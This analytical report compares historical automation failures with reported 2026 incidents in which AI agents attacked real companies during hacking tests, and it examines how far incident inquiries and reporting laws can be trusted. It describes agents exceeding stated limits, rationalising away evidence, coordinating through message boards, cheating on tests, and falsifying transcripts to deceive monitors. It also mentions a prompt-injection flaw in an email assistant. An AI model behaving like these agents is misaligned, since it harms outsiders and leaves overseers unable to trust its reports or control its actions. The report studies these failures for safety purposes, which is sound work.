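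Telling people that they are responsible seems to achieve less. It did not reduce bias among users of an AI hiring tool, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they made pilots accountable. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

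Human approval alone adds little when requests are frequent and routine, or when the approver sees only information the agent selects. It can also be too slow, as in a large missile attack. In these cases, limits that don't depend on a person's attention, such as a blocked internet connection or the automatic trading cap that Knight lacked, are more dependable. Adding an approver can make a system less safe if the organisation removes other safeguards because a person is reviewing requests.

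An organisation can find out which situation it is in by copying Anthropic's experiment. It can occasionally show approvers dangerous requests that the system will not carry out, and record how many they stop. If they stop 14%, the organisation should assume in its safety case that they will miss 86% of real dangerous requests.

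## Machine error: mistaken identity, badly set goals and biased reasoning

If human approvers miss most dangerous requests, much of the outcome depends on the machine. In these cases, some machines put an object in the wrong category. Others identified the object correctly but then followed a bad rule, and several AI agents crossed a limit they had already stated, after arguing that they could. Fixing one of these faults may not help with another.

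### Four kinds of misclassification

Misclassification covers at least four faults. The older cases include an example of each, and three of the faults have a reasonably close counterpart among the AI agents of 2026.

| Fault | Earlier case | Closest case in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| The right category is missing | Uber's software could not give a pedestrian the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. | None established |
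| A category is too broad | The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile also fitted a descending Tornado. | Anthropic's internal research model took unrelated computers for other contestants' targets. |
| A label is attached to the wrong thing | The Vincennes's crew attached a stray military signal to an airliner. | Mythos 5 took routine network traffic as a sign that an outside programmer belonged to the exercise. |
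| The label is right, but the inference about what is permitted is wrong | Waymo's cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past it to avoid blocking it. | Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and assumed that it had permission to attack. |

The fault in Uber's system does not carry over to language models, because it depended on a fixed list of goals. A language model has no such list and can describe a situation in any words, but it can still neglect a possibility it is able to describe. The early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally wrote that the computers it was attacking might have nothing to do with its exercise. Anthropic found this idea in 1% of the passages of the model's reasoning, while 87% treated the targets as part of the exercise.

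The internal research model made an error closer to the Patriot's. When it lost its target, it inferred that computers at neighbouring addresses must also belong to the competition. When Anthropic re-ran the model from the point where it had identified a real company, the model seldom stopped again, and it never stopped when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. When they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it stopped every time. How the model classified the target therefore affected what it did, which meets the third part of the test.

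In another experiment, the researchers gave the model only unambiguous evidence that the systems it had found were real. The model left those systems alone in every run but then started looking for other targets that might be simulated, whereas a Patriot battery with tighter criteria would simply have held its fire.

Mythos 5's mistake about the project's maintainer closely resembles the one made aboard the Vincennes. During AISI's test, it saw computers inside the exercise regularly looking up GitHub and other common services. When researchers later asked whether the maintainer was real, it often cited those lookups as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues note that nothing connected the lookups to this maintainer. However, Mythos 5 kept attacking even after clarifications that the maintainer was real, and there is no good evidence that the mistake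 caused the attack.

Opus 4.7's mistake about permission passes all three parts of the test, since telling it that access was forbidden stopped the attack. The same mistake about the same company occurred in four separate runs of the exercise, so it was not a fluke. In re-runs, the model's reasoning addressed whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time.

When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 what the system was, the model on average put the chance that a real company had made an arrangement with the organisers at 47%, and the chance that the company was unrelated at 25%. A 25% chance of attacking an unrelated company should have been enough to make it stop and check.

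### Scenario fulfilment and biased reasoning

The Vincennes's crew, expecting an attack, and Mythos 5, expecting a simulation, both explained away evidence that should have made them doubt those expectations. The missing radar signals did not convince the crew that the aircraft was harmless, and Mythos 5 took a large number of real internet domains as a sign that the simulation was very elaborate.

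In both cases, observers who had not been through the same events judged the situation better. People on the Sides, which was not in the gun battle, thought the aircraft might be an airliner. Fresh copies of the Claude models, shown one piece of evidence at a time, recognised the real internet much more often than the models had during their tasks. For the internal research model, the rate was 66% for fresh copies and 31% during tasks, a smaller gap than Mythos 5's.

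Challenging Mythos 5 did not reliably correct it. When it conceded that its actions might do harm, Anthropic's researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2% when questioned. The internal research model responded better, admitting at least some bias every time. In 28% of its answers, it changed its mind and accepted that the internet was real.

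The behaviour is similar, but the causes may differ. Fogarty's medical advisers emphasised stress, and Rogers had less than four minutes to decide. Anthropic's models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run, and a model has no body to be stressed. The errors also ran in opposite directions, because the crew mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat while Mythos 5 dismissed real people and companies as props. Mythos 5's errors let it continue with the task, which is why researchers suspect training that favours finishing tasks.

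Language models learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits of self-justification from it, but nobody has shown that this explains Mythos 5's behaviour.

The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Practising under stress might help a ship's crew, but there is no reason to expect it to help a model. A developer can instead give the evidence to a copy of the model that has not seen the earlier work. This takes little time or money, but the copy may share other faults with the original and will lack any useful context from that work.

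### Judging an attack harmful and carrying it out

Misclassification also explains less than it seems to, because models could often classify the situation correctly when asked. In AISI's experiments, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking the maintainer would harm a real person, then attacked when it resumed the task.

Anthropic found a similar gap in its internal research model. When researchers asked whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real, it answered no 225 times out of 300. In 210 of those 225 cases (93%), it carried on with its task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing what it planned to do. The stated principle gave little protection, although not all of these answers are contradictions, since a model can consistently refuse to attack real systems and deny that it has found one.

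One possible explanation is that models often don't consider harm unless someone raises it. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the transcripts where models continued the attack and found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in 11% to 57% of them, depending on the model. They suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, a reminder would be most useful just before a risky action, which fits Anthropic's finding that recent reminders worked much better than earlier ones.

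None of the older machines could show this kind of gap. Uber's software had one prediction of where Herzberg was going and acted on it. The nearest parallel is the human operator, Vasquez, who knew that Uber banned operators from using phones while driving.

### Whether the machine could stop

Some machines identified their situation well enough but had a badly chosen goal or stopping rule. In these cases, a safe way to stop or report failure could have limited the harm.

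| Case | Could it stop safely? | Could it report the problem in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Only in part. The brakes worked, but the software held back hard braking. | No. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. |
| Cruise, 2023 | Yes. The car had stopped and could have stayed there. | Not before it moved again. It did not wait for a remote worker. |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | No. The command for giving up did not work. | Not established |
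| Anthropic's internal research model, 2026 | No. It had no way to abandon the task. | Not established |
| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Not established | Some agents saw no obvious way, and none tried. |

Uber and Cruise had sensible reasons for their rules, but the rules failed when the assumptions behind them were wrong. Uber's delay made sense only if there was a second to spare. Cruise's rule of pulling over after a collision depended on the software knowing what the car had hit, and Cruise needed a different default for when the software was uncertain.

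Uber's software did not brake hard once a collision was unavoidable, whereas the AI agents kept trying to reach a flag they could not get by permitted means. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said that tasks with no apparent solution had "pushed" its models towards more transgressive methods.

Training may have encouraged this persistence. Anthropic found that flaws in some of Mythos 5's computer-use training tasks had made the intended solution unavailable. In these tasks, the model sometimes decided that the websites or applications were simulated, then made up data or guessed large numbers of passwords. This happened in only about 0.025% of its training episodes, so it is at most a clue to the cause.

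When Anthropic offered the internal research model a way to quit just after the target had shut down, the model always quit. When the offer came later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it quit within ten actions in only 40% of runs. An exit is therefore more useful before an agent has started looking for alternatives.

An agent that is allowed to exit a task may abandon it merely because it is hard. In 18.6% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model invented an excuse for giving up. Anthropic addressed this problem in its experiment by requiring a valid justification for any exit.

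Some agents will not stop even when given a way to do so. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents faulty programming tasks and told them to write "ABORT" if they could not complete the work as specified. In some conditions, more than 90% cheated instead.

### What has no clear precedent

In the 2026 incidents, agents recruited one another and gave reasons for crossing limits they had recognised. Neither behaviour has a clear precedent in the older machines.

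Older machines could spread or repeat an error, but they did not recruit or persuade each other. Two Patriot batteries reinforced each other's false reports, and seven Waymo cars drove into construction lanes on the same day. OpenAI's agents influenced each other in ways that people always have: they assigned each other work, asked for volunteers and cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue.

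This also happened with agents other than OpenAI's. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the research strategist Anderson notes that separate copies of Mythos 5 in AISI's test coordinated through public code repositories, and that they shared GitHub accounts other agents had created.

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how agents proving mathematical theorems spread a method of cheating without recruiting anyone. One agent discovered that it could redefine a theorem's symbols so that an unproven statement became trivially true. The system automatically saved every accepted proof in a shared library, where agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

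Anderson argues that testing agents one at a time can miss such problems, because a group may behave in ways that its members do not individually. Developers' published safety reports contain few tests of groups. But Anderson also notes that, in the evidence from OpenAI, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. The board may therefore have attracted badly behaved agents as well as making them worse, and separating those effects requires an experiment.

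### Vaid's experiments on cheating

Vaid, of Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, and specified the predictions and analysis in advance. About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or write "ABORT". A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code to produce the wrong answer the test expected. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. The system automatically labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not.

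Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 33% of team agents in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Teams were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, and Vaid traced most of the difference to that sentence. When single agents were given the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and were not given it.

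Seeing a successful cheat had a larger effect. The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One accepted cheat | 96% | 44% with no accepted cheat |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% | 96% without the note |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% | 20% with the same warning and an unlabelled cheat |
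| A new problem, after an accepted cheat earlier in the conversation | 70% | 32% after an empty record |
| A new problem, with only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% with notes from an agent that had seen an empty record |

Agents seem to have treated the "accepted" label partly as permission, since changing only the label changed how many of them copied the same code. But they could also learn from the record how to pass an otherwise impossible test, which probably helps explain why rejecting cheats gave limited protection. When an AI reviewer judged the code, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw a cheat went on to cheat.

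Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was assigned to cheat and 64 to submit honest work. Three rounds after the first cheat appeared, 30% of the other agents were cheating if the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% if they posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. The comparison between warnings and silence is the stronger evidence, because Vaid controlled whether the honest agents posted warnings, whereas most cheating neighbours started cheating during the experiment.

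The evidence that cheating carries over to new work is mixed. Cheating carried over within one conversation, but the effect nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. A shared record therefore looks more dangerous than any lasting change in the agents, although Vaid did not test whether training on such records would cause a lasting change.

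GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack, was among the OpenAI models that cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw such a cheat. This doesn't establish that Anthropic's models are generally better at resisting bad examples, because Vaid tested only one of them and cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

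Anthropic's simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack supports the idea that training matters. Although the simulation included a message board where other agents had left instructions for the attack, none of eight production Claude models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged cheating attacked in 38% of runs.

Vaid's results make it more credible that peer influence contributed to OpenAI's incident, especially as investigators could not re-run the main model. The results do not prove it, because Vaid's agents broke a rule about software tests and harmed nobody, and a model that copies a teammate's code might still refuse to help break into a company.

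### Whether older machines are a misleading comparison

A critic could object that comparing radar, MCAS and braking software with AI agents is misleading because those systems did not plan. An agent can look for another way to reach its goal when someone blocks the first one.

The evidence about fixes supports this objection. Uber's revised software braked in time in a simulation of the Tempe crash, and the cutout switches stopped MCAS. By contrast, Anthropic calculated that Claude Code's automated check would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident. In a small set of re-runs, the model often tried something similar after being blocked.

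This persistence varies between agents, however. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after it was blocked. Uber's and Cruise's software also planned, in the narrow sense of choosing paths through traffic, but it could not invent a new kind of action.

Many failures also came from what people had built around the machine. Boeing assumed without adequate testing that pilots would counter MCAS, and Anthropic assumed that its models had no internet access. These assumptions would have been dangerous whether or not the machine could plan.

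An agent's choices sometimes resemble those of the people in the older cases more than the behavior of the machines. Boeing employees who discussed how to describe MCAS to limit extra training were looking for a way around an obstacle, as an agent might. But people are influenced by their careers, reputations and legal duties, and there is little reason to assume that these pressures would restrain an agent.

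The older machines help identify conditions that let an error do harm, such as an overly broad category or the lack of a safe way to stop. But they reveal little about what an agent will do once someone has closed the route it was using, which developers can find out only by testing the agent after the fix.

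## How far the inquiries can be trusted

Nearly everything known about these failures comes from inquiries, which have predictable faults. Investigators start from a bad outcome and work backwards, which affects both the cases they choose and the causes they find. Inquiries into AI agents have the added problem that the company under investigation usually decides what investigators may see and publish.

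### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was because one knows that it happened. Anyone reading OpenAI's records from June 2026 knows that an alert about agents using a message board was followed by an attack on Hugging Face, but the on-call staff who let the test continue saw only the alert. To judge them fairly, an investigator would need to know how many similar alerts they had handled and how many had come to nothing. The number could be large. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that automated monitoring of AI systems produces many alerts that people then have to check.

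Evidence from before an accident is less prone to hindsight bias. A Boeing test pilot judged his own slow response to MCAS "catastrophic" almost six years before the Lion Air crash, so the danger could be recognized without hindsight.

Hindsight can also make fixes look better than they are. OpenAI estimated that its new monitor would have caught the Hugging Face attack early, and Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour seen in its own incidents. But both companies knew what the monitors had to find. A harder test uses attacks the monitor's designers have not seen. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its staff and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities.

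### Accidents without a denominator

Inquiries rarely cover the occasions when the same system worked safely. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from the major developers acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. These incidents show that the problem is not confined to one company, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because the count includes only failures.

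Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests shows how much depends on the missing number. It covered 141,006 runs and found three incidents. One incident comprised four runs, so six runs went wrong. But a model could attack an outsider only if it had a working internet connection, and it had much less reason to do so if it could finish the task as intended. Suppose that only some of the runs combined an open connection with a task that the model could not finish properly:

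| Runs that gave the model an opportunity and a reason | Runs that went wrong | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 (every run searched) | 6 | 0.004%, or 1 in 23,501 |
| 6,000 (hypothetical) | 6 | 0.1% |
| 60 (hypothetical) | 6 | 10% |

The accidents are the same in every row, so studying those six transcripts more closely would explain much about what happened but could not show which row is right.

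Even the number of accidents is open to argument. Sidhu and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem whether to count repeats of one failure as one incident or many. Here, counting runs instead of incidents doubles the rate.

Companies that search harder find more incidents, so one that never looked would have fewer on record. Anthropic began its search because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Automated searches also miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

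### Single root causes and Leveson's alternative

Investigators tend to find the kind of cause their methods are designed to detect. Anthropic at first described its models' attacks as mainly an operational failure, and added alignment failures after running experiments to look for them. Järviniemi and colleagues state that their report on the UK incident covers only the role of alignment.

The categories in an incident database can have the same effect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* gives the example of two accidents involving the same autonomous vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misidentified a stop sign. A coarse classification could record both as collisions with a similar technical cause, leaving out the difference that matters most for a repair.

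A search for a single root cause is especially narrow. The investigator traces events backwards until something looks fundamental, then stops, and the choice of stopping point largely determines who gets the blame. In the Tempe crash, the investigator could stop at the operator looking down, Uber's decision to remove the second operator, or Arizona's light regulation.

Nancy Leveson's alternative is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), the method behind McCarthy's study of the Tornado shootdown. It asks why each level of control failed. In outline, the analyst takes these steps:

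1. Define the loss, the hazard behind it and the limits that should have prevented it.
2. Map who or what controlled each part of the system, from the machine up to the regulator, including the instructions passed down and the information passed back.
3. For each level, establish what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable with the information available.
4. Look for problems that affected several levels, such as poor communication or commercial pressure.
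5. Recommend changes to the whole structure.

Asking why an action seemed reasonable at the time partly guards against hindsight bias. But McCarthy's study showed that CAST has its own bias, because investigators who use it tend to find weaknesses at every level.

Applying the same question to the Hugging Face attack shows how little of it outsiders have been able to examine:

| Level | Why control failed, on present evidence | Who has examined it |
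|---|---|---|
| The agents | They recognised the limits of the task and ignored them. | OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team |
| The test | Many tasks were impossible, and supposedly isolated agents shared a software service. | OpenAI, and the outside team in part |
| Monitoring and response | Managers did not understand the significance of the message boards. | OpenAI |
| Training | OpenAI thinks it sometimes rewarded agents for breaking limits. | OpenAI |

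The explanations become less independent higher up the structure, which is also where a company has the most to lose from them.

### What investigators need to see

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) set out the information needed to find the causes of an agent incident. The outside team at OpenAI had some of it:

| Information needed | What it includes | What the outside team had |
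|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, web pages read, chains of thought and actions, with times, for both the model and the software around it | About 1,300 transcripts with chains of thought. Most lacked a little activity, and none gave the times of individual actions. |
| System documentation and access | The exact model version and settings, a record of changes, and a way to run the model | No access to the main model. OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used it. |
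| Tool information | What each tool allowed, how the agent gained access to it, and any errors | A copy of the main message board, and other data that OpenAI supplied on request |

Wijk and colleagues had to estimate when each action took place, and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions.

Ezell and colleagues distinguish between what a company should include in an incident report and what it should keep in case investigators ask for it. Complete logs often contain personal data, so a report might include only a redacted version. But companies do not keep logs indefinitely. In 2025, Anthropic stored users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let approved customers opt out of storage. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident about seven months after it happened, and only because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. Similar transcripts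 might not exist for an incident involving a customer's agent.

Missing logs can make two different failures look the same. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email make the office assistant reveal private data. Outsiders could not see Copilot's chain of thought, so they could not tell whether it had mistaken the instructions for its user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Better email filtering might help in both cases, but only the second would suggest a problem with the model's alignment.

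### Who sets the terms

| Inquiry | Who chose the scope | Who could redact or edit | Could investigators compel evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB investigations | The board | Companies check facts but take no part in the analysis. | Yes, by subpoena |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July and August 2026 | OpenAI set the dates, and the parties agreed seven questions. | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. | No |
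| METR's team inside Anthropic, since October 2026 | METR publishes its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. | Anthropic, within categories set in advance | No |

The seven questions in the OpenAI inquiry covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The agreement left out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, a question METR had earlier said such an inquiry should answer.

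OpenAI also limited the report to thirty direct quotations from chains of thought, so the investigators paraphrased others. They could, however, describe the terms they worked under and say whether important information was missing. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report noted it.

Critics argued that such a report should not be called independent. OpenAI could remove material from it, and METR's access to the next incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted a neutral body with the NTSB's access and editorial freedom, imposed by law if companies would not agree to it.

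Wijk and colleagues acknowledged in the report that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from sharing information voluntarily had affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

The report includes findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, such as agents knowingly going out of scope. But the critics' concern was reasonable. A company that regrets inviting investigators can refuse them next time, so investigators who hope to be invited back have a reason to soften doubtful points, and readers cannot tell where that happened. The NTSB does not have this incentive, because a company cannot refuse its investigations.

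Anthropic has since offered METR broader terms. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that six researchers have company laptops and office space. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. It can require METR to redact information such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

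Redaction can still leave readers with very little to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could disclose this and publish its main conclusions. The assessment concerned the speed of research, not an incident, and its broader redaction rights suggest that it had separate terms. But it shows how redaction can leave readers having to trust an assessor's judgement about secret facts, whereas someone who disagrees with an air accident report can reinterpret the published facts.

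METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI is sharing its transcripts of the Mythos 5 attack with METR for an independent review. Neither review appears to have come out by early December 2026. METR's list of updates, which runs to 5 November, doesn't mention either one, but it also omits the Hugging Face report. METR's agreement with Anthropic was initially for eight weeks, and they can extend it.

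The main accounts of the Claude incidents so far come from the model's developer and from a government tester whose choices contributed to one of the incidents. These accounts have had some outside checking. A few researchers at AISI and Anthropic could read unredacted transcripts of the AISI incident, and Anthropic published the transcript of the PyPI attack so that others could examine its interpretation.

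### Recordings, stated reasons and re-runs

After a plane crash, investigators can compare the flight recorder with what surviving witnesses remember. In an agent's transcript, the actions are like the flight recording, and the chain of thought is closer to testimony, which may be incomplete or self-serving. Anthropic revised its diagnosis because it recognised that it had relied too heavily on its models' stated beliefs.

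The recording is not always reliable either. Some of OpenAI's agents learned to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the transcript showed a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this falsification in 96 transcripts. All were small, obvious tests, and the agents had to take visible steps to set them up. But more skilful falsification would have been harder to find, and the investigators' automated search missed at least one known case. In October METR called for developers to protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

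Records held by someone else are a useful check, as Hugging Face's server logs were on the timing of the attack.

Investigators can run an AI agent again, which is the great advantage of investigating one. AISI could put Mythos 5 back at the moment before its attack and give it different evidence, whereas nobody could return the Vincennes's crew to 06:51 and add an altitude display. A rerun is only possible if the developer keeps the model and lets investigators use it. OpenAI did not let investigators use the main model in the Hugging Face attack.

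Re-runs are also more reliable if the model cannot tell that it is in one. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their re-runs because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. If later models are even better at recognising simulations, re-running may become less useful as agents become more capable.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's output describes the test as simulated. Mythos 5's output during the incident itself had described real people as simulated, and other models have produced similar statements in ordinary use. A model that does harm whenever it takes a situation to be simulated is dangerous if it often mistakes real situations for simulated ones.

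### What companies have to report

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues set out what the definition covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, that results in death or injury
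- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, which probably helps explain why California officials said it fell below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act adopted the same definition.

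The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it has caused. Article 73 allows two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and 15 days for other cases. These deadlines apply to high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for such systems to December 2027 at the earliest.

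Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Under a 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice, their reports were to include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Ezell and colleagues pointed out that the EU had not explained how to carry out that analysis or what information to use.

California's provision on deception covers one kind of danger before it causes harm, but the EU definition excludes near misses. Aviation authorities investigate serious near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting those involving AI. Rules that require reports only after harm will repeat the selection problem, because regulators will learn mostly about failures that ended badly.

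### A standing investigator and the effect of lawsuits

Senator Markey's proposed investigative board and the bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board would give the United States a standing investigator. To be effective, that investigator would need powers suited to AI. METR's proposal for independent investigations, as The Decoder describes it, includes running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. A board could do little of this if the company had already deleted the model or the logs, so it would need the power to order companies to preserve them.

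Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical knowledge to analyse incidents in depth. The NTSB's party system is one way to get that knowledge from manufacturers.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators' practice of placing examiners inside the largest banks. An embedded team can learn how a company works before anything goes wrong, and may see near misses that nobody would report. But METR works under an agreement with the company, without the legal authority that bank examiners have. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they assess, but a team that uses the company's laptops and offices depends on it to some extent.

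Lawsuits may make companies less willing to cooperate. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Less than three months earlier, OpenAI had published a chronology of the warnings it had missed. Such a document could help plaintiffs prove that an attack was foreseeable, so other companies may decide to publish less. It is too early to know whether they have. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* had already identified uncertainty about liability as a reason for incomplete reporting.

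Companies might also route their inquiries through lawyers. Anthropic's redaction categories include legally privileged material, so a company with similar terms could use this approach to keep more of an incident out of an outside report.

Legal action can also reveal facts that a voluntary inquiry does not. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which METR could not do at OpenAI. In the Cruise case, prosecutors went further than the company's own law firm had.

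Aviation allows both investigations and lawsuits by keeping them separate. Families who sue after a crash can use the facts the NTSB gathered, but not the board's report. A law creating an investigator for AI accidents could likewise let courts use transcripts and logs, but not the investigator's conclusions.
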